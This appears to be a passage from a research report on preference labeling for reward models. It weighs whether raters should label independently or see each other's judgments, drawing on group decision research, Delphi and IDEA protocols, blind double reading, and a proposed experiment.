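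Social decision schemes are rules that describe how a group turns its members' opinions into one answer. Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976) studied them on two tasks with right answers in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*. In this line of research, one member who has the answer to a math problem can usually convince the rest. On vocabulary or general knowledge questions, that member usually needs support from one other person. On matters of judgment, the majority usually prevails.

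On hard items, the group's accuracy depends heavily on how many informed raters it takes to persuade the rest. Suppose each of five raters has a 40% chance of knowing about the drug interaction. If one informed rater is enough, the group gets the item right 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If it takes two, the group is right 66% of the time. If the majority always prevails, it is right 32% of the time, the same as in a vote without discussion.

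Groups also discuss questions with a correct answer differently from questions of value. Kaplan and Miller (1987), in *Group Decision Making and Normative Versus Informational Influence*, gave groups one kind of question or the other and told them to decide unanimously or by majority. Members influenced each other mostly through facts and arguments when there was a correct answer, and mostly through pressure to conform to other people's preferences when the question called for a value judgment. This pattern was stronger under the unanimity rule, and opinions shifted most when groups had to decide the value question unanimously.

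Two raters who must agree on whether a short or a long answer reads better are in much the same position. Voting has a drawback, though, since the groups that settled the value issue by majority were the least satisfied. The experiment also seems to have used only one issue of each kind, so part of the difference may come from the particular issues chosen.

### What raters can learn about each part of a label

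A preference label usually combines several judgments. For the headache question, a rater has to decide whether each answer is medically accurate, does what the user asked, and reads well, and how much risk it leaves the user with.

A colleague can help most with claims of fact, but two raters who agree that something is an error can still disagree about how much it matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that errors lead to split labels partly for this reason and partly because they are hard to spot.

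Raters can only partly check whether an answer follows the user's instructions. If a user asks for three bullet points, anyone can count them, but many requests have more than one sensible reading. One prompt in HelpSteer2 tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response describes itself as a server, and the other displays a database's command prompt. Unclear requests contributed to raters' disagreement in about a fifth of the split pairs that Zhang and colleagues read closely. Another rater can point out a reading that the first one missed but can't know which reading the user meant.

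Judgments of risk mix facts with values. A pharmacist can tell Owen how likely one dose of ibuprofen is to harm someone who takes lisinopril, and how serious the harm would be. But those facts don't settle how small a risk deserves a warning, or how many warnings an answer can include before people stop reading them. Raters in MultiPref also split over when a model should refuse. In one example, the prompt asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response said there were none while the other listed some. Refusals on safety grounds played a part in 16% of the split pairs sampled from MultiPref but in none of those from HelpSteer2, so how much this kind of disagreement matters depends heavily on the prompts.

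Raters have least to learn from each other on matters of taste. Zhang and colleagues found that formatting played a part in 20% of the split pairs from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2, and aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%. (A split can have several causes, so the percentages overlap.) In one pair, the answers to a question about whether to give a gold or a silver necklace were 356 and 53 words long. Ruth can't show Owen that he is wrong to prefer the shorter answer, but she can point out something he would have cared about if he had noticed it, such as a line in a poem that doesn't scan.

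If Owen gives only an overall label and changes it after reading Ruth's note, we can't tell which of these judgments he changed. He may have looked up the drug interaction, or he may have concluded that people on this project like long answers.

### What the raters are there to do

What raters can usefully learn from each other also depends on which of Coyne's three roles they have: extending the designers' judgment, supplying evidence, or exercising their own authority. Coyne divides evidence into evidence about facts and evidence about what a community thinks, and works out how a developer should choose raters and use their labels in each case. The table adds what each role seems to imply about raters seeing each other's judgments, which is an inference from Coyne's framework.

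| What raters do | Coyne's advice | Inference about exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | Choose people who judge as the designers would, and test them on examples the designers have labeled | Show raters the designers' decisions. A peer's label helps only if it predicts those decisions |
| Give evidence about a fact | Choose people with relevant knowledge. A majority label is usually enough | Collect labels privately, then let raters exchange reasons they can check |
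| Give evidence about a community's views | Choose a representative group, don't test raters on agreement, and keep the percentage on each side | Show nothing before the final label |
| Exercise authority | Choose a representative group at random, and don't test raters on agreement | Let raters talk to each other if they wish, but keep designers and reviewers from steering them |

On questions of fact, Coyne defends majority labels with an argument based on Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem generalizes the earlier calculations, in which a majority of raters was right more often than any one of them. It assumes that raters judge independently, so they should label privately before they exchange reasons.

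Measuring a community's views is like running an opinion poll. A pollster who showed people the results so far before asking their opinion would partly measure the effect of those results. Even an accurate correction changes the poll from a measure of what people think now to a measure of what they would think if they knew more, although a developer may want to know that too.

The answer is less obvious when raters act as an authority. Coyne compares raters in this role to a small legislature, and legislators normally debate before they vote, so discussion doesn't have to weaken raters' authority. Pressure from the designers would weaken it, because raters are supposed to be independent of them. Coyne argues that designers undermine raters' authority if they select raters who agree with them, train raters with worked examples and overrule raters who differ. Raters can therefore discuss their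 judgments with each other and still be independent of the designers.

Coyne makes a related criticism of Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, but also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. In Coyne's view, this diluted the workers' judgments with the researchers' own, though it may have been necessary in practice.

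Raters can have several roles when judging one pair of answers. Coyne treats the accuracy of advice about medication doses as a matter of evidence, and an assistant's tone as largely up to its designers. By analogy, raters judging the headache pair would provide evidence about the drug interaction but stand in for the designers on length. If they give only one overall label, no single rule about seeing each other's judgments suits every role. Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for each quality, but acknowledges that this takes more computing power and leaves open how much weight each quality should get.

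### Why disagreement is worth keeping

When raters differ because they want different things, the developer can learn from their split how users are likely to differ. Reward models often lose this information even when the dataset contains it. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, which run from 1 to 5, and measured the gap it predicted between the two answers in each pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. When some strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, it was 1.34, closer to a clear win than to a tie.

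Training Bradley–Terry reward models on every rater's label instead of the combined one didn't enable them to identify the pairs of answers on which raters strongly disagreed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between the predicted scores for two answers could pick out these pairs. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen pair with strong disagreement as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry models scored 0.44 on MultiPref and 0.49 on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer, rather than a single score, reached about 0.62 and 0.58 and predicted raters' choices at least as well. A developer who collects independent labels to learn about disagreement therefore also needs a reward model that can represent it.

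*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains how a standard reward model handles hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the model's input. In the paper's example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

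Suppose 80% of the students are well-off and each lose one unit of benefit by reading about the grants, while the other 20% each gain ten. Mentioning the grants produces an average gain of 1.2 units (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of the labels oppose it. The developer can't tell from the labels alone how much the minority cares. If the students saw a running tally and some of the 20% went along with it, the developer might not even learn that a minority existed.

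Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count if every pair is equally likely to come up and the model can fit any scores. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives. The model can therefore rank an answer first even when most raters prefer a different one. Suppose the headache question gets a short answer, a long answer, and a long answer full of typing errors. If 60% of raters rank them short, long, error-filled, and 40% rank them long, error-filled, short, then the long answer has a Borda count of 70% and the short answer has 60%.

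| Answer | Average share preferring it, independent labels | Average share preferring it, if everyone follows the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 100% |
| Long | 70% | 50% |
| Long with errors | 20% | 0% |

When raters label independently, the long answer gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer the short answer to the long one. If raters in the minority see the vote counts and go along with the majority, the short answer gets the highest score instead. The winner of each of the three pairs stays the same, so a developer who checked only those winners would find no effect from showing raters the vote counts.

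Siththaranjan and colleagues built reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer in order to detect hidden context. They tested them on HH-RLHF, in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. In one model, the text itself explained 89% of the variation in scores after training only on the helpfulness labels, and 77% after training only on the harmlessness labels. After training on the combined data, the text explained only 53%, with the rest attributed to hidden context. The model had thus detected that the labels reflected two different goals, although its training data did not show which group each label came from.

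The method did less well on ordinary differences between raters, perhaps because many small differences in taste are harder to detect than two sets of instructions. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it picked out split pairs only slightly better than chance (0.55 and 0.57). It predicted raters' choices 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 65% and 68% for standard models trained on the same individual labels. Their own version, which also used ties and the strength of each preference, reached 0.62 and 0.58 on split pairs.

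Most projects also have too few raters per pair to measure a split well. If 70% of people prefer the short answer, five independent raters will all agree 17% of the time, and the pair will look uncontested. With ten raters, this happens less than 3% of the time.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) at Google Research used real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety and similar subjects to simulate comparisons between two models, varying the number of items and the number of raters per item. Adding items helped more with matching the majority's verdict, but adding raters was better for capturing the range of opinion, which often took more than ten raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total could give reliable results if researchers divided them well, for example into 50 items with 20 raters each rather than 200 items with five.

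Korn and Welty studied testing models, not training reward models. Training may depend more on having a wide variety of prompts than on knowing precisely how raters split on each one. But a project that pays for ten raters to see a range of opinion would waste much of that money by letting them copy each other.

### First answers may not be settled preferences

Independent labels are less valuable if they record only a passing impression. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many raters have no settled preference to record. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions even when they have no opinion, and that they often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out.

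The evidence comes from two datasets in which people rated answers or prompts on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, when the same person rated two nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

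Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone rated an identical exchange very differently. They attributed 57% to people having no real preference and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages describe only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that most labels are meaningless.

Inconsistent raters also affected the overall results. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters judged prompts to be about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. A ceiling effect may explain part of this gap, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent without necessarily judging more carefully. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They say it is still unknown whether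 removing or down-weighting such raters would improve a reward model.

The form of the question affects preferences too. Dsouza and Kovatchev had their students judge the same pairs in two ways, once by choosing between the responses and once by scoring each response separately. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students had agreed with each other. The two formats gave opposite preferences about 12% of the time, and the other mismatches involved a tie in one format. Most pairs that caused strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. Some disagreement that looks like a lasting difference between people may therefore depend on how the developer asked the question.

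If first answers are this changeable, raters might give more considered answers after hearing a colleague's reasons. A colleague could point out that the two reactor prompts ask for the same thing, and the rater would probably correct the 0. But neither would have much reason to offer about "Hi there!", and discussing it would mostly lead them to agree on a preference that neither had before.

Many cases fall in between. One PRISM participant rated the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem either balanced or evasive, depending on what the reader has in mind. If another rater calls it evasive, the participant may settle on a low rating without weighing the two views. A developer could check for this by asking again a few days later, with different wording and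 without the other rater's note on the screen. If labels given after discussion change less under those conditions than labels given before it, discussion has probably helped people work out what they think.

### What happens when people deliberate for a weekend

Deliberative polls give people far more time to form an opinion. The organizers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups with trained moderators, put questions to competing experts, and answer the interview questions again at the end.

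In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether deliberation makes preferences easier to combine. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. A Bradley–Terry model would give all three answers the same score, just as it would if raters had no preferences.

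Circles can't arise if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the same line. Preferences over short, medium and long answers are single-peaked if each person has a favorite length and likes the others less the further they are from it. Someone who likes the short answer best and the medium one least doesn't fit. List and colleagues measured the largest share of people whose rankings all fit one such line.

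That share rose after deliberation, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who showed greater knowledge at the end. Participants didn't generally agree more about what to do. List and colleagues suggest that people instead come to see the choice in the same terms. Someone who learns about energy policy may start to see coal, natural gas and wind as points on a line from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive, and still disagree with others about which point to choose.

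Discussion can therefore be useful without removing disagreement. But the benefit matters only when people rank at least three options, and most preference raters compare only two answers per prompt. Talking to each other may also account for only part of the change, because the participants had briefing materials and experts, which a rater with a 15-minute limit doesn't have.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion changes after deliberation to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, though the link depends on how one defines a good argument.

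Critics reply that discussion favors people who are confident, educated or used to being listened to. Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Deliberative Distortions?*, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls. They measured whether members' views became more alike, whether groups became more extreme, and whether they moved toward the initial views of their male, better-educated or higher-income members. They found no strong or routine tendency toward any of the three.

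This result is reassuring about deliberative polls, but it doesn't show that the critics are wrong about rating work. The moderators at these weekends try to prevent anyone from dominating, don't steer people toward or away from consensus, and let participants keep their own opinions. The consensus meetings at GlobalLogic, as one worker described them, had none of these protections.

### Labels that change when preferences don't

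A rater's labels can also change when their preferences haven't. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed this with a simple delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants first learned that each move lost a point, each coin earned a point and reaching the destination earned 50. They then compared pairs of short paths and said which was better.

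Some participants saw how many points each path had earned. Others saw each path's regret, meaning how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones, and a control group saw only the paths. The two measures can favor different paths, because a path may collect more points in the few moves shown while heading the wrong way. Seeing either measure shifted participants' choices toward the paths it favored, although nobody had told them to use it and all three groups had learned the same scoring rules. Training people to use one of the measures also changed their choices in the same game. Rewording the question had a weaker effect that was significant only in some cases.

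A vote count or a colleague's reason could also change which feature a rater uses to compare two answers. In this study, the researchers knew what the participants were supposed to value, so they could show that some of these changes helped a program learn it. A developer who asks people which of two chatbot answers they like can't check this. Steering raters this way makes sense if the raters stand in for designers who know what they want. But if the raters represent the public, the designers could end up measuring their own influence on the raters instead of what the public prefers.

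Raters may also change their labels on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which people who knew they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it a norm. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain from false labels under the Borda count. In the example with three headache answers, the 60% who like the short answer best could falsely claim to prefer the error-filled answer to the long one. The long answer's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the short answer would win with 60%. One rater among thousands could hardly affect the result this way, but raters who could see the votes and talk to each other would know when false labels would help.

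## Which procedures keep the first judgment and still let raters correct each other?

Several procedures have people record a private judgment before they see anyone else's. The best known is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, began developing in the 1950s for questions whose answers experts can only estimate.

### Delphi

In a Delphi exercise, each person first answers a questionnaire privately. The organizer then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually the median and the range that contains the middle half. Everyone answers again, and there may be further rounds. The result is the median of the last answers, so participants don't have to reach agreement.

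Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, reports tests at RAND in which groups of 11 to 30 students estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. After one round of feedback, the group's median was closer to the truth on 89 questions, further from it on 51 and unchanged on 80. Pooling the independent answers would give the first-round median, so feedback improved on pooling more often than it made the estimate worse, although the typical gain was small.

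Answering a second time doesn't by itself explain the gain. When one group answered again a day later without feedback, its median improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. Another group answered again after half an hour and improved on four but got worse on seven.

As with the Zurich students, the answers moved toward each other much faster than toward the truth, and Dalkey concluded that they had converged too far.

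Later studies mostly favor Delphi over plain averaging. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), a review, found that Delphi groups did better than a statistical average of individual answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Delphi also did better than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two, but it didn't consistently beat other structured procedures. But *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010), in which 227 people estimated ten percentages, found no statistically significant overall difference in accuracy between Delphi and meetings. Delphi was more accurate on two questions and equally accurate on the other eight.

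A preference project would need to adapt the Delphi method, because the usual summary of a choice between A and B is a vote count. Showing raters that four of five people chose A would risk the herding that Becker, Guilbeault and Smith found when people revised their votes. It would be safer to keep Delphi's private first answer and anonymity, but send raters each other's reasons instead of the vote count.

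In one of Dalkey's experiments, though, people with unusual answers explained them, and the organizers passed the explanations on to the group. This group improved no more than one that received only the numbers. But the explanations were just further opinions from students who couldn't look anything up. Dalkey noted that nobody had tested giving groups hard information as feedback, which might work better. Ruth's note about the drug interaction is hard information if Owen can check it.

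### IDEA

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion to the private rounds. People research a question, make a private estimate, and see how it compares with the others. They then discuss the evidence with a facilitator's help and make a second private estimate. The organizer averages the second estimates. The discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and bring out contrary evidence, and it doesn't have to end in agreement.

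Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on forecasts about Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They divided 76 people into eight groups that discussed the questions by email. For one question, participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, divers would see on an average two-minute tow behind a boat. One participant had answered 60, noticed the mistake during the discussion, and changed it to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14.

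Discussion helped less than averaging did. On a logarithmic error score where 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the worst, the typical individual scored 0.042 before discussion and the typical group average scored 0.031. After discussion, the typical group average fell to 0.027. Six of the eight groups became more accurate and two became less accurate. The typical participant moved closer to the truth in 67% of their changes, but the typical group's average moved closer in only 52%.

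Averaging more people's first estimates wouldn't have produced the same gain, since the average for all 58 people who completed both rounds scored 0.030. But there was no control group that made a second estimate without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. The process took five weeks, and about a quarter of participants dropped out after the first round.

Forecasting whether an event will happen is closer to choosing between two answers. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) used IDEA to estimate the probabilities of geopolitical events, and report in *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* that it performed well compared with equal weighting. But forecasters could adjust a probability slightly, which a rater choosing between A and B can't do.

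### Discussing only the items that split

A labeling project can save money by adjudicating only the items on which the private labels differ. The RAND experiments offer some support for this. Average error rose steadily with the spread of the first answers, and feedback tended to make already very accurate groups less accurate. Dalkey therefore suggested skipping the second round on questions where the first answers were probably good.

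Raters' confidence could help identify which items need adjudication. Individual students' ratings of their own competence did not identify a more accurate subgroup, but the group's average rating did indicate which of its answers were more accurate. A project could send an item for adjudication if raters split on it or most of them felt unsure.

This rule misses mistakes that all the raters make. If only 40% of raters know about the drug interaction, three independent raters will all wrongly choose the short headache answer 22% of the time (0.6³), and nothing will flag the item. A project therefore also needs to send a random sample of unanimous items to a specialist.

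### When a second reviewer sees the first label

A reviewer who starts from the first label, as HelpSteer2's reviewers probably did, may simply approve it, so a second review isn't necessarily an independent check.

In England's breast screening program, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. The second reader can see the first reader's decision at some centers but not at others. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2022) compared the two arrangements in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, using records of more than a million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to agree if they could see that decision. This matters because a disagreement at the centers in this study triggered a further review.

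The odds of recall were about 8% lower when the second reader was blinded, and there was no clear difference in how many cancers the readers found. Of the women they recalled, 22.1% had cancer, compared with 20.6% without blinding. Blinding therefore seems to have spared some healthy women further tests. But the difference is small, and the researchers didn't assign centers at random, so other differences between centers may have contributed.

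Fingerprint examiners face a similar choice, since a second examiner often verifies a match knowing what the first one concluded. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The examiners who verified the match knew that a colleague had already made it.

In an experiment by Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), some experts compared fingerprints without knowing anyone else's conclusion, while others saw conclusions that supposedly came from an earlier examiner, in one group a famous one. The experts who saw conclusions gave fewer definite answers, and fewer wrong ones, than those who judged blind. Novices who did the same task were more easily led into mistakes. Experienced reviewers may become more cautious when they see another person's label, but preference raters are often more like the novices.

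Another advantage of blind verification is that separate examiners rarely make the same false match. In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) gave prints to 169 examiners. The examiners made very few false matches, and no two made the same one. A second blind examination would have exposed every false match as a disagreement. It would also have caught most of the missed matches, but not all, because several examiners often missed the same ones.

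A labeling project can blind its reviewers with little effort by hiding the first label until each reviewer has chosen. The reviewer then sees the label and the reason for it, and can still learn from them. Blinding adds more work when reviewers normally skim, because they then have to read both answers properly.

### Showing an AI's label last

Some projects now use a language model as the second reader. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the language-learning company Duolingo, for which annotators marked what short sentences in 11 languages reveal about the speaker, for example that someone who says "My wife is smart" is an adult. The project showed a model's output only after people had made their own judgments, partly because Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had found that suggestions sway annotators.

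One annotator relabeled the sentences in each language. A senior expert then audited a random sample and reviewed selected cases where the annotator and the model disagreed. If a case remained unclear, the annotator's label stood, so the model's output could prompt a review but couldn't decide the label.

The model did find cues that people had missed. For example, the original annotators hadn't marked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as suggesting a vegetarian speaker. For most attributes, they had marked only about half of the sentences that were labeled positive in the end. That overstates how often people miss such cues, because Gao and colleagues deliberately picked many sentences on which the model and the original labels disagreed. They also didn't compare their procedure with one that shows the model's label first, so the dataset shows that having people judge first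 is practical, but not how much it improves the labels.

### The headache item, step by step

A preference project could combine these ideas. Suppose Owen, Ruth and a third rater, Sam, label the headache item.

1. Each reads both answers in full and privately records which is medically sounder, which they would rather receive, and why. The project locks these labels.
2. If they split on which answer is sounder, each sees one reason from the other side. The screen shows no names, job titles or vote counts.
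3. Each has two minutes to check the claim, and can then revise the medical label or leave it alone.
4. The project stores both labels, the reason each rater saw, and any explanation for a change.

When raters split on an item, each sees a reason for the opposing judgment, so Owen learns that at least one person disagreed with him but not whether he is in the majority.

| Rater | Sounder, first label | Opposing reason shown | Sounder, revised label | Would rather receive |
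|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | A, slightly | Only B mentions the drug interaction | B | A |
| Sam | A | Only B mentions the drug interaction | A, slightly | A |
| Ruth | B, much | Only A says when to get urgent help | B, slightly | B |

Owen looked up the interaction and changed his mind. Sam also confirmed the interaction but still thinks leaving out the emergency advice is worse. Ruth hadn't noticed the emergency advice and became less sure. The medical labels have gone from 2–1 for A to 2–1 for B, and the reasons for the change are on record.

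For the medical question, the project should train the reward model on the revised labels if they are more accurate than the first labels on items with known answers. Otherwise, it should keep using the first labels.

The revised labels shouldn't count as independent votes, because Owen's new label depends on Ruth's note. The project could instead use the majority's measured accuracy. If revised majorities are right on 85% of comparable items with known answers, the reward model should give B an 85% chance of being sounder, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of ln(0.85/0.15), or 1.73.

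When raters are asked which answer they would rather receive, all three first labels should go into training. The labels favor A by 2–1, and a score gap of ln 2, or 0.69, preserves that split. A second round might not change much, since Dalkey mentions some evidence that people hardly converge after feedback when they report their personal feelings.

The developer still has to decide how much weight to give medical soundness relative to brevity. Some projects record only one overall label, so someone has to read the raters' written explanations to decide which changes to accept. A checked fact would justify using the revised label, but a remark about length would not. The person deciding shouldn't see which answer the change favored.

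### What the exchange costs

The alternative to an exchange is to spend the same time on more independent labels. Suppose a private label takes three minutes, including the reason, and an exchange takes each rater two more. Three raters then spend nine minutes labeling an item privately. If they split, the exchange adds six minutes, enough time for two more independent labels.

If each rater is right with probability p, independently, the majority on an item that has split 2–1 is also right with probability p. Two more labels change that to

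Accuracy on split items = p(1 − (1 − p)²) + (1 − p)p²

The first term covers items where the original majority was right and the new raters don't both vote against it. The second covers items where the majority was wrong and both new raters correct it.

With p at 70%, the two extra labels raise accuracy on split items from 70% to 78.4%, so the exchange has to beat 78.4% to be worth paying for. With p at 40%, as on the drug interaction, the extra labels lower accuracy from 40% to 35.2%, which is much easier for the exchange to beat. A project can use its known-answer items to estimate p for each kind of question, then choose between extra labels and the exchange for each.

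Raters would split on 63% of items when p is 70% (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³). The average item would then take about 12.8 minutes, compared with 15 if every item went through the exchange.

Conversation adds relatively little time when raters need several minutes or an hour to compare two answers. In Ho and Yin's experiments, a worker's two minutes of conversation took as long as seven or eight more dog labels, but only as long as five license plates or two transcriptions. Written reasons avoid the wait for a conversation partner, which could last three minutes or more in these experiments.

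### An experiment that would test the effect on reward models

All of these costs and accuracies concern labels, while a developer cares about the reward model trained on them. An experiment could measure the effect directly by assigning 8,000 pairs of answers at random to four procedures, each with its own randomly assigned raters:

- Independent labeling: five raters label each pair without seeing any other judgment.
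- Visible tallies: five raters label each pair in turn, and each sees the true count of earlier votes.
- Visible reasons: three raters label privately, read an opposing reason if they split, and may revise.
- Discussion: three raters label privately, talk for two minutes if they split, and may revise.

All raters would write reasons, because having to justify an answer may itself make people more careful. Each procedure would get 500 paid hours, or 15 minutes for each of its 2,000 pairs. The two exchange procedures would save time on unanimous pairs, and raters could use that time to label more pairs. Any time raters wait for partners would count toward the discussion procedure's 500 hours.

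The researchers would train the same kind of reward model several times on each set of labels to see how much the results vary by chance. In the visible-reasons and discussion conditions, they would also train models on the private first labels alone. Comparing these with models trained on the revised labels for the same pairs would show how the exchange between raters changed the results.

Two tests would then evaluate each model. The first would use 2,000 new pairs in which specialists had confirmed that one answer contained a factual error. The correct answer would be longer in half of them, so that a model couldn't do well just by favoring longer answers. The second would use new pairs, each judged independently by at least 20 new raters. It would measure how closely the model's predicted probabilities matched the raters' split and whether the model picked the more popular answer.

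| Compared with independent labeling, the model does | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Better on both tests | Exposure improves the data, and the developer should use it generally |
| Better on facts, worse on fresh raters' splits | Use revised labels for factual disputes and first labels for taste |
| No better on facts, worse on splits | Raters are mainly herding, and labels should stay independent |
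| No better on facts, better on splits | Exposure helps raters notice things that other people care about, such as a confusing layout |
| About the same on both | Independent labeling is preferable because it is simpler |
| Worse on both | Exposure spreads mistakes and hides disagreement |

Comparing the other procedures would help explain the result. If showing raters each other's reasons improved the model's factual accuracy and showing them tallies didn't, the content of the reasons would be the likely cause. A developer could skip scheduling conversations if discussion did no better than written reasons. If a model picked the popular answer as often as the other models but predicted 90–10 splits where fresh raters divided 70–30, its training labels would have overstated how much raters agreed.

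With 2,000 pairs in the factual test, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. A finding of "about the same" would therefore rule out a large effect but not a small one. The researchers should also report results separately for items that most raters get wrong on their own, because an average dominated by easier items could hide a gain on these.
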